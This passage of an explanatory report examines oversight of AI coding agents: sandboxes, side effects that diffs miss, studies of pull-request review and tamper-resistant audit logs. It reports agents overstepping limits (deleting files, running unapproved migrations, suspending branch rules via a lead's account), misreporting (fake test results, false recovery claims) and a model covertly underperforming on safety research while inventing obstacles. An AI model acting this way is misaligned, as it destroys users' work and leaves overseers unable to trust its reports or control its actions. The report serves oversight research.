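Coverage also varies between GitHub Copilot's agents. Once the user turns on the command-line agent's sandbox, the agent runs MCP servers inside it by default. The cloud agent's firewall does not apply to MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub says the firewall should not be considered a comprehensive security solution.

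### Local sandboxes and cloud machines

The main advantage of running a background agent on a remote machine is that the owner's private files were never on it. A local sandbox has to list what the agent may not touch on a laptop full of personal documents and saved logins, while a cloud machine starts with little more than a copy of the repository. If the agent wrecks the cloud machine, the owner can discard it and start again.

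Vendors therefore feel able to remove approval prompts altogether. Cursor's cloud agents run without them because each agent has its own machine. Copilot's cloud agent can reach common package registries by default. When its firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then see that a package tried to contact an unexpected server, which someone approving commands locally may never learn.

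The remote machine still needs some connection to the owner's systems. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says that a cloud session can affect any service it has access to, and that stopping a request does not undo commands or network requests that have already finished. Deleting the machine would not reverse the shop's database migration or cancel its new subscription. Cloud work is also less convenient because unsaved work, local tools and test databases don't transfer automatically.

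### Useful work needs access

A sandbox limits how far harm can spread, but the agent can still make any mistake that its permitted files and channels allow. Those mistakes take effect immediately unless the sandbox also holds changes until someone releases them. Tighter permissions prevent more mistakes but also reduce how much of the work the agent can do.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new ability must be configured and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse and found that the sandbox suited the task poorly in 41 of them. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors, yet still let agents delete project files or leak credentials. Repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox pushed users to switch it off, much as repeated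 approval prompts push people to approve everything.

The two file edits in the shop's task fit inside any of these sandboxes, and installing the package requires access to one outside server. The database migration is harder to contain, because most database drivers can't use Claude Code's proxy and so can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an approved server. Anthropic suggests running such a script outside the sandbox, with the user's full access and a prompt each time, and advises reading it first because the agent may have edited it. The owner is then back to approving a single action. The agent could rehearse the migration on a copy of the database inside the sandbox, but someone would still have to run it on the live records.

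The agent must reach a payment page to buy the subscription, and a proxy that checks only the server's name will allow a $2,000 order as well as a $20 one. The agent also needs a working mail account to send the emails. Without one, it can't promise refunds to the wrong customers, but it also can't notify the customers who are due a refund.

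## What happens during a run that the final diff never shows?

Git computes a diff from the saved files, so the diff reliably shows what changed in the code. But it compares only tracked files in one repository at two points in time, and an agent does a lot between those points. Execution-time side effects are the changes a run makes to the world while the agent is working, apart from the requested output. Reading a secret belongs with them, because the secret may leave the machine afterwards.

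The shop's agent could cause side effects of at least nine kinds:

| Side effect | Example from the shop | What reaches the diff |
|---|---|---|
| Files outside the project | The agent empties a folder of invoices on the owner's laptop | Nothing |
| Project files that Git ignores | A setup script overwrites the file with the database password | Nothing |
| Secrets read | A script reads the owner's SSH key | Nothing, unless the agent copies the key into a tracked file |
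| Network requests | The new package contacts an unknown server | Nothing, unless the address appears in the shop's own code |
| Install scripts | The package's script changes the terminal settings | The package's name and version, but not what the script did |
| Database writes | The migration changes live customer records | The migration script, if the agent commits it, but no records |
| Cloud resources created or deleted | The agent rents a test server and leaves it running | Nothing, unless the project describes its servers in a tracked file |
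| Remote branches changed | The agent overwrites a colleague's branch | Nothing, if the pull request comes from another branch |
| Jobs started by the pull request | Opening it runs tests and publishes a preview of the shop | Nothing, though results may appear beside the diff |

Zhong and colleagues explain that Git misses so much because it doesn't track anything outside the repository, or any file inside it that the project's settings exclude. Programmers often exclude passwords and very large files this way, so a diff can omit the files that matter most. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete along with everything else.

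Many teams describe their cloud servers in a configuration file. If an agent deletes one of those servers with a direct command, the file still lists it and the diff contains no change. The owner may find out only when the service stops working.

An agent can damage colleagues' work on remote branches. One report collected by Zhong and colleagues describes Claude Code force-pushing another contributor's branch, which replaces the branch's history on the shared server with a rewritten one. A pull request from a different branch would not show this.

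Opening a pull request can also have effects before anything merges. Many projects run automated jobs that execute the proposed code in every new pull request, sometimes on machines that hold credentials. Some projects also publish a preview at a web address. If the shop's preview uses the live payment settings, a visitor could pay real money through code that no one has reviewed.

### A clean diff after a damaging migration

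Suppose the agent writes a first version of the shop's database migration and runs it on the live records. The script treats two orders as duplicates if the same customer spent the same amount on the same day, and it deletes the second. Some customers had ordered the same thing twice, so the script deletes 300 genuine orders.

A check then fails. The agent finds that the rule was too broad and rewrites the script so that it only adds a field and marks likely duplicates. The second version runs without errors, and the agent commits only that version.

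The owner opens a diff with about 20 sensible lines. The new field has a clear name, the rule for marking duplicates is careful, and the tests pass because they use a small sample database. Even an expert who read every line would have good reason to approve it. The agent replaced the faulty script before saving anything, so the script isn't in the diff. The diff also doesn't show that orders are missing, because customer records were never in the repository.

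Rejecting the pull request wouldn't help either. It would keep the good script out of the shop's code, and the 300 orders would still be deleted. The owner can recover them only if someone notices they are gone and the database has a backup that includes them.

Agents do run unapproved migrations. In another report from the same collection, Claude Code wrote a migration by hand and applied it without permission, although the project's written instructions prohibited this.

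### Two losses before there was a diff

In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up their system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, which quotes the developer's Reddit post, the agent decided it had put the backup in the wrong place and, while trying to delete that copy, erased everything in the developer's profile folder. It then replied, "Sorry, typo." The agent was using a Unix-style command line on Windows, which writes the path to users' folders differently, and it apparently mistook the profile folder for a temporary backup.

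The developer wrote that the agent had wiped "my entire drive", but the command that Tom's Hardware reproduces names only the profile folder. Even so, Windows keeps most of a person's documents and settings in that folder. The task involved no code changes, so there would have been no diff to review.

In a second case, in September, a developer gave Claude Code more careful instructions for repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data. He asked it to copy the files it needed, make and test its fixes on the copies, and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

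According to the Russian news report *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to clear out the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

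The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer considers the other 48,218 to be live project files. The deletion took 103 seconds, so he had little chance to intervene even if he was watching. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished.

The script also damaged the local Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names afterwards, but it had lost the contents needed to restore the files, InternetUA reports. Reddit users criticized the developer, with some reason, for having no up-to-date copy on another server. Without one, the same mistake destroyed both the work and the record that a diff would have come from.

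The press accounts rest on the developer's own post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov notes that no one has independently confirmed the number of files, and that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux layer. File limits that allowed changes only in the mirror would probably have prevented the loss.

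Single posts like these are weak evidence, but OpenAI has acknowledged similar deletions by its own model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux says the company investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access with no sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point the setting for the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

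Some users don't notice at first that an agent is deleting files outside the project. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project. The agent started deleting files across the whole drive, and the user realized this only when error messages appeared about files the agent had no permission to delete. The user puts the loss at 700 GB.

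### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports of file misuse from between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

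The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits. The researchers first labeled 100 reports by hand. An agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own, reviewed the rest of its labels and refined the definitions as they went.

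The percentages in each row leave out reports that didn't contain the answer:

| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over or corrupted files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Inside the project 58%, system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets outside the project 13% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
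| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing was wrong 68%, apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

In 42% of the cases, then, the harm was outside the project, so the project's diff could not have shown it to any reviewer. Some of the harm inside the project would also be missing from the diff. In one report, Claude Code reset a project folder and destroyed two days of uncommitted work. Git had no saved version of that work, so a diff could not show that it was gone.

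Most users noticed the harm immediately, but some harms, such as a wiped drive, are obvious. Deleted code can go unnoticed for longer, especially if an error message disappears along with it. The 8% who never noticed were typically victims of silent credential theft, and security researchers reported those cases. Users also can't rely on an agent's closing summary to warn them, because in two-thirds of the cases the agent showed no sign of recognizing the harm.

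Anyone who checks only after the run may find damage that can't be undone. In 40% of the cases, full recovery was impossible, often because the lost files were personal data without a backup or uncommitted work. Another 29% took real effort to recover from, such as restoring from backups, and the remaining 31% were easy to fix, for example with one Git command.

These percentages describe public complaints, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary run. People are more likely to write about a lost drive than about a mistake they quickly reversed, which probably makes the 40% too high. Harm that nobody noticed rarely leads to a report, so the 8% is probably too low. The 49 exploits reflect what security researchers chose to test. Claude Code's 97 reports don't show that it is the most dangerous product, because the study doesn't count how many people use each one, and some vendors' public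 issue trackers are much busier than others.

Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, contributed to the incident in 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model simply took a wrong action. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the user's instruction from the model's working text when it shortened a long session. A rule such as "never touch the live database" can disappear this way during the long, unattended runs that end in a diff.

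### Tests that inspect the environment

Controlled tests avoid the reporting problem, because researchers can check every run for damage. Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a build or a code check, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code caused the damage in ten and asked the user in one. Copilot also caused damage in ten, with a different exception. Gemini CLI caused damage in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked for permission every time, but its prompt showed only the command, not its hidden effects, so a user might well have agreed.

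A diff would have shown many of these effects, since deleted source files appear as long blocks of removed lines. But it would probably have missed at least one, a setup script's reset of a file of passwords and settings, because projects usually tell Git to ignore such files. The agents did much better when they could see the effects. With YoloFS, an experimental filesystem that listed the changed files after each command, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 projects.

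*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong et al., 2026) is a much larger test, with 212 programming tasks that each contain a trap, such as an unsafe package or a misleading instruction in a file. Programs then inspect the files, databases and server logs to determine whether the harm actually occurred. Each task also has a harmless version to show whether the agent can do the work at all, because an agent too weak to install a package would otherwise look safe.

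When an install script sends out credentials, the agent's trajectory (the full record of its messages, tool calls and results) may contain only an installation command and a success message. Confirming that the credentials arrived requires the receiving server's log.

Feng and colleagues tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caused verified harm on 20.9% of the tasks whose harmless twins it could reliably complete. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex did so on 63.6%, although it passed slightly more of the harmless twins. The lowest rate was 18.7%, for Qwen3.8-Max in the Pi harness. So programming competence is a poor predictor of how much damage an agent will do during a run.

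These rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday work, because every task had a trap and the researchers counted a task as harmful if any of its four runs caused harm. Opus 4.8's average rate per run is therefore between 5% and 21%. The researchers also switched off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and sandbox, which might have stopped some of the harm, and left only a container around each test. Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

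Unsafe packages were the hardest kind of trap. In one run, Opus 4.8 restored an old version of a package and confirmed that it worked, but never checked whether it met the project's security requirements. In a diff, that choice would look like an ordinary version number.

Caution during the run didn't always prevent side effects either. One agent had to rename data files with an already installed tool. It was suspicious of the tool, so it first tried it on copies in a temporary folder that it called a "sandbox". But a separate folder doesn't limit where a program can write. The agent rejected the tool and renamed the files itself, yet the check found ten junk files in the real project.

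In another run, a user asked the model Kimi-K3 for a software release that included making customer support files downloadable without a login. Kimi-K3 recognized that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing. It went ahead because its harness instructions were to work autonomously, and it recommended a security review only in its final report. A reviewer could easily have spotted the one-line settings change in the diff, but by then the agent had already published the release.

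## How much does review of the finished pull request catch?

Review can keep a bad change out of the shop's software, but it can't undo what the agent did during the run. Even for the code, it is hard to say how much review catches. Researchers mostly count approvals, comments and merges, because public repositories record those but not the faults that reviewers miss.

### Rules about who may approve

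GitHub lets administrators protect a project's main branch, so that a change can merge only if it meets set conditions. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes how these rules worked at Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team, and lists others that GitHub offers:

| Rule | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another account must approve | An author merging a change alone | An agent may be operating the other account |
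| The requester's approval doesn't count (for GitHub's own agent) | The person who assigned the task being the only approver | A colleague may approve without reading |
| Named tests must pass | Merging code that fails them | The tests may not cover the fault |
| New commits cancel earlier approvals | Merging a version that nobody approved | Reviewers may approve again without looking |
| Code owners must approve | Changing certain files without the people named for them | Those people may be overloaded |

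GitHub says that new commits also cancel approvals from its AI reviewer, Copilot, and that administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve each kind of change. Billing code might need two approvers, and test data one. The author can count as an approver, so when a rule requires only one, nobody else has to review the change. If a rule requires none, a change written by a bot can merge before any person has seen it. Claude can also approve a change that no model has reviewed, unless the policy requires a passing review.

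Anthropic released this feature in November 2026 as part of Claude Ship. It also includes one agent that reviews pull requests and another that fixes failed checks and works through review comments, according to KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026).

### Approvals that nobody may have made

Manji's study shows that pull requests can satisfy a review rule without anyone knowing whether a person reviewed them. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, people and agents at Bashi AI merged 263 pull requests into the main branch. All had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from the technical lead's account.

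Manji, the technical lead, had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which. On GitHub, they all look like ordinary approvals by Manji. Manji's account could also change the protection rules, and in earlier weeks agents had used it to suspend the rules for individual merges. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the rules.

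The company's two other engineers answered questions about their reviews. One usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" and relied on review agents for the rest. Both said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data. One ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. Two people are a tiny sample, but their answers suggest that reading the diff may be less useful than running such tests.

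### What reviewers visibly change

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand 717 of 9,799 agent pull requests that had drawn human comments in popular open-source projects. Of the rejected pull requests, 35.7% had a clear technical failure, 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection. Of the merged ones, 15.4% had visibly been corrected, half by the agent after feedback and half by the reviewers themselves.

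People rejected 37% of the full set. Together, these figures suggest that review visibly stopped a faulty change in about 13% of cases and improved a change in about another 10%. Automated tests account for some of the stopped changes, because the researchers counted a failed test as a technical failure. The improvements mostly concerned missing tests, test settings and project conventions, not the core of the change.

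79.1% of the merged cases showed no sign of correction. A reviewer who reads a good change carefully can leave the same record as one who barely glances at it, so the lack of corrections doesn't mean that nobody read the code.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

If people stop reading permission prompts after seeing too many, they might do the same with pull requests. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and divided the 11,429 reviews into tenths by experience.

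Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

In the same repositories, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues rather than longer reading. They think habituation under a growing workload best fits the whole pattern.

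Better code could explain much of this pattern, and the study has no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during 2025, and reviewers who find fewer faults should approve more and comment less. Experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against this explanation, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. People may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

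The approval rate is a little misleading because it is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, one of the three reviews is an approval, so the rate is 33%. If the agent's next pull request needs only one comment before approval, its rate is 50%, even if the reviewer was just as careful.

A follow-up on the same reviews also weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined about 10,000 of the comments and found no steady decline in how varied, specific or actionable the wording was. The average length stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the ones they wrote were about as substantial as before. This doesn't rule out habituation, because a reviewer who skips a file leaves no comment to analyze.

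### More changes reviewed, mostly by the person who asked for them

A study with a wider sample seems to show the opposite trend. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull-request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the unreviewed share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, about 14%.

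Much of this review came from the developer who had invoked the agent. The table gives each project equal weight and covers the whole period, so its no-review figures are higher than those for all pull requests in early 2026:

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
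| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Only about a quarter of agent pull requests involved a second person, compared with nearly half of human ones. This may matter less for agent pull requests, because the developer didn't write the code and may notice mistakes that its author would miss. But the developer wrote the task, and may overlook mistakes in those instructions. If the shop's owner tells the agent to treat any two equal payments on one day as duplicates, the owner will probably find nothing wrong with code that does that.

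The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what regular reviewers did during a review. The periods they studied also barely overlap. Suppose that people once reviewed 50 of every 100 agent changes and caught 40% of the faults in those, and now review 86 and catch 30%. Each review would catch a smaller share of faults, but review as a whole would catch about 26% of all faults instead of 20%.

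Other measures also conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of agent pull requests drew no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code.

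Some of those comments direct the agent rather than criticise its work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were commands to steer the agent, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A long thread may therefore mean that someone was still doing the work rather than checking it closely.

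Agent code may also be harder to judge because it looks finished. In thousands of blog posts and forum threads studied by Agarwal and colleagues, developers warn that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) used a language model to judge whether pull requests came with suitable tests, and agent changes scored better than human ones. But the model agreed with human labels only 4% to 60% of the time, far below the 80% they had required in advance, and they concluded that its scores partly reflected presentation.

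### Review by other models

Duma and colleagues found that 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests were reviewed only by agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an agent's sign-off should replace human approval except where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain that the team now tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (merged changes that the team takes back out). Several agents look for bugs in each change, other agents vote on the findings, and the author sees only those that survive the vote. A classifier then decides how many people, if any, must review the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through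 more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) reports that the team's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%, and calls the process good. The figures are encouraging, but the revert share leaves out problems nobody noticed. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still be reverting 20% more pull requests than before.

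Paddo's main complaint in the post is that every reviewer is Claude. When a model reviews code, it may miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes when writing code. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is one developer's count, and it doesn't give a detection rate because it leaves out the bugs that Claude caught.

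Measuring a detection rate properly requires a set of known bugs. One document in Agarwal and colleagues' collection reports that CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, caught about 82% of planted bugs with a 15% false-positive rate. Other documents criticize such tools for catching style problems but missing faults that appear only under heavy use. Planted bugs may also be easier to find than the ones agents introduce in real work.

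AI review tools can also make many comments that aren't worth acting on. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools were merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. They looked closely at 98 of the AI-reviewed pull requests that were never merged. In 60% of these, at most three in ten of the tool's comments were worth acting on. The gap in merge rates may have little to do with the tools, however, since maintainers may leave the changes they care least about to AI review.

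### Changes too large to read

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. A person would have to read about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, to read that much code in that time.

GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). That comes to over 10,000 lines per working day. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work.

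At this scale, tests largely replaced reading the code. Tests suit a rewrite unusually well because developers can check the new program's output against the old program's for the same input. They can't check the shop's repair this way, because it is meant to change how the software behaves. Even in a rewrite, the two programs can match on every test and still differ in cases nobody thought to test, such as malformed or hostile input.

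Relying on tests also makes faults in the testing system more serious. At Bashi AI, a script that merged approved changes read the wrong status and recorded four changes as passing when they had not passed. Branch protection was off at the time, so nothing else blocked the merges. The team later fixed the script so that it checked the specific test result for the exact version it was about to merge.

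### Work the agent left out

A reviewer can question any line in a diff, but is much less likely to notice a better solution that the agent never wrote. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

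OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks under two descriptions. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the task was described as research on AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during training, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

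This is a narrow result about one model and one kind of work, and it isn't evidence that agents hold back on shop software. OpenAI could measure the gap because it compared the same kind of task under two framings. A reviewer usually has one diff and no second attempt to compare it with, so if an agent finishes 10% of a hard task instead of 16%, the shortfall looks like a result of the task's difficulty.

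Ordinary omissions are easier to catch if the reviewer decides beforehand what a complete solution must include. The shop's owner could list cases to test, such as a customer who clicks twice by accident or one who wants two of the same item, and check that the finished code handles each one. A reviewer who also had the full trajectory might find a working solution that the agent had dropped, although OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior.

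## What do audit logs make possible?

An audit log could show that an earlier script deleted 300 orders, which nobody can learn from the shop's final diff. An audit log is a chronological record of an agent's actions and their results that software writes automatically during the run. The agent's trajectory contains much of the same information, but a good audit log adds events that the agent doesn't see or control, such as a person's approval or the database's own count of deleted rows.

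A log has four main uses, and each needs different information:

| Use | The shop owner's question | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing harm | Did anything go wrong? | The result of each action, such as the number of rows deleted, and a limit to compare it with |
| Explaining it | Why did the orders disappear? | The exact commands with their arguments, their results and any failed attempts, in order |
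| Assigning responsibility | Who asked for this, and who allowed it? | The person, agent and account behind each action, the permissions in force and any approvals |
| Guiding repair | What needs restoring, and what else is now wrong? | The data as it was before, and the later actions that relied on the change |

An entry such as "ran migration, success" would be almost useless for any of these. If the log also held the script's text, the owner could see that the script treated equal payments on the same day as duplicates. To restore the orders, the owner would still need their old contents.

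### One missing field

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a log against a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent followed the rule, the agent broke it, or nobody can tell. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every database deletion. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains.

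Bashi AI's pull requests had this gap, since no field showed whether the technical lead or an agent had approved them.

Logs also tend to leave out failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent looks up customer records and writes an email. A policy check blocks the first version, the agent changes it, and a person approves the new one before it is sent. The log shows only the lookup and the sent email, so an auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the check.

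Nobody can add such details after the run if the software never captured them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks developers to record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Most agents write their logs to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). An agent that wipes the wrong folder by mistake also wipes any log inside it. The paper recommends letting only the program that runs the agent write to the log, in storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a US government cybersecurity center has also called for logs that agent systems can't tamper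 with.

Hash-chaining a log makes tampering detectable. Each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before it, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry. A digital signature lets outsiders check the log without trusting the system that produced it. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason to leave out these protections.

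A published or shared trajectory also needs protection, because someone can edit it without changing the code it produced. In *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a program around the agent inserts extra read-only actions into the run as seals. Each seal depends on the actions it covers, and checking the seals exposed at least 95.5% of single edits to the protected parts. Zeng and colleagues still prefer signed logs where a trusted program can write them.

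Audit logs are still incomplete. For example, an install script's actions may appear only in the records of the operating system, the network proxy or the server that received the data.

A complete log may also hold personal data and access tokens, which creates a privacy risk and makes the log a valuable target for attackers. The shop needs the contents of the deleted orders to repair the damage, but the owner wouldn't want them in a widely shared log. One compromise is to keep the old records in a restricted backup and put only a reference to them in the log.

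### Why the agent's own summary is no substitute

Reading the agent's closing message is much quicker than reading a log, but the message is least reliable when something has gone wrong. In the 290 public reports of file misuse, 68% of agents whose reaction was known carried on as if nothing were wrong, and 11% misstated what had happened. As examples of misstatements, Zhong and colleagues describe one agent that claimed to have fixed every bug when it had fixed none, another that produced fake test results, and a third that made up recovery steps.

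The more common problem is probably that the agent doesn't detect its mistake. It gets information about its actions mainly from what its tools return, and a command that deletes the wrong files can finish without an error. In one report, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

The harness writes its log independently of the model, so the log can include changes that the agent's summary omits. If the summary mentions only a new database field but the database recorded 300 deletions, the owner can investigate the discrepancy.

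### Does the trajectory help a reviewer?

A trajectory might also help reviewers find faults in the code itself. To test this in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had three combinations of model and harness each complete 113 programming tasks, producing 339 implementations with trajectories.

The reviewers were models, not people: GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every implementation in two different review programs. The answer key was synthetic too. A model compared each implementation with a reference solution and wrote comments on its problems, 882 in all. Recall is the share of these comments that the reviewer also raised:

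| What the reviewer received besides the code repository | Average recall |
|---|---|
| The diff | 23.03% |
| The diff and the full trajectory | 25.87% |
| The diff and only the messages from the trajectory | 29.03% |
| The diff and the full trajectory, organized as an evidence-linked map | 30.35% |

The full trajectory improved recall in four of the six combinations of coder and review program. Recall fell slightly in the other two, where GPT-5.6 Sol had written the code. The reviewers opened only about 10% of the trajectory text, so they probably missed much of what might have helped them.

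With the evidence-linked map, the reviewer turns the trajectory into a list of questions before looking at the code. Each question cites the event that prompted it, and the priority questions also name a place in the code and a specific check.

An agent's claim can show a reviewer what to test, even when the claim is wrong. In one task, an agent extending a data-conversion library wrote that its new function would still follow developers' custom conversion rules. The reviewer tested this with a rule that always returned 999, but the new function returned 1.

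The map did best on comments about faults that explained why an implementation failed its task. It recovered 40.40% of these comments, compared with 22.90% from the diff alone, though there were only 51 of them. The median cost per review was $1.13 to $2.06 with the map and $0.36 to $0.56 with the diff alone. Adding only the messages cost little more than the diff and produced most of the overall gain.

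Some of the improvement may not come from the trajectory's record of the run. The trajectory includes the user's request, while reviewers who had only the diff received no task description. Reviewers given the map also processed about three to six times as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the answer key, did the reviewing and judged which comments matched, so any blind spots it has could affect all three steps. However, when Luo and colleagues tested the method for writing the key on 100 pull requests written by people, it recovered about 81% of human reviewers' comments.

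Even the best method missed about 70% of the comments, and the study didn't measure how many of the reviewers' own comments were wrong. It also tested only for faults in the code, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer with a trajectory would notice 300 missing orders.

### Repair needs links between actions

Finding the cause of a mistake doesn't identify everything that followed from it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 88 with auditing how agents used it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. The 27 include works that restore an agent's own memory or undo half-finished tasks. Fewer works covered reversing an external effect, such as a payment.

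Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to what systems record. To make repair possible, a system has to record which stored information justified each action at the time the agent takes it. It also has to record where that information came from and what authorized its use. If the information later proves wrong, reviewers can follow these links to a limited set of decisions to revisit. Few systems keep such links, so auditing and rollback tend to fail together.

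Suppose the shop's agent saves its faulty list of duplicate orders, and a later session uses the list to promise refunds by email. If the audit log linked the list to every email that relied on it, the owner could find those emails without searching the mail and payment records by hand.

The survey covers research literature, so commercial products may do better or worse. Better records also wouldn't make every external effect reversible.

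### What the EU AI Act requires

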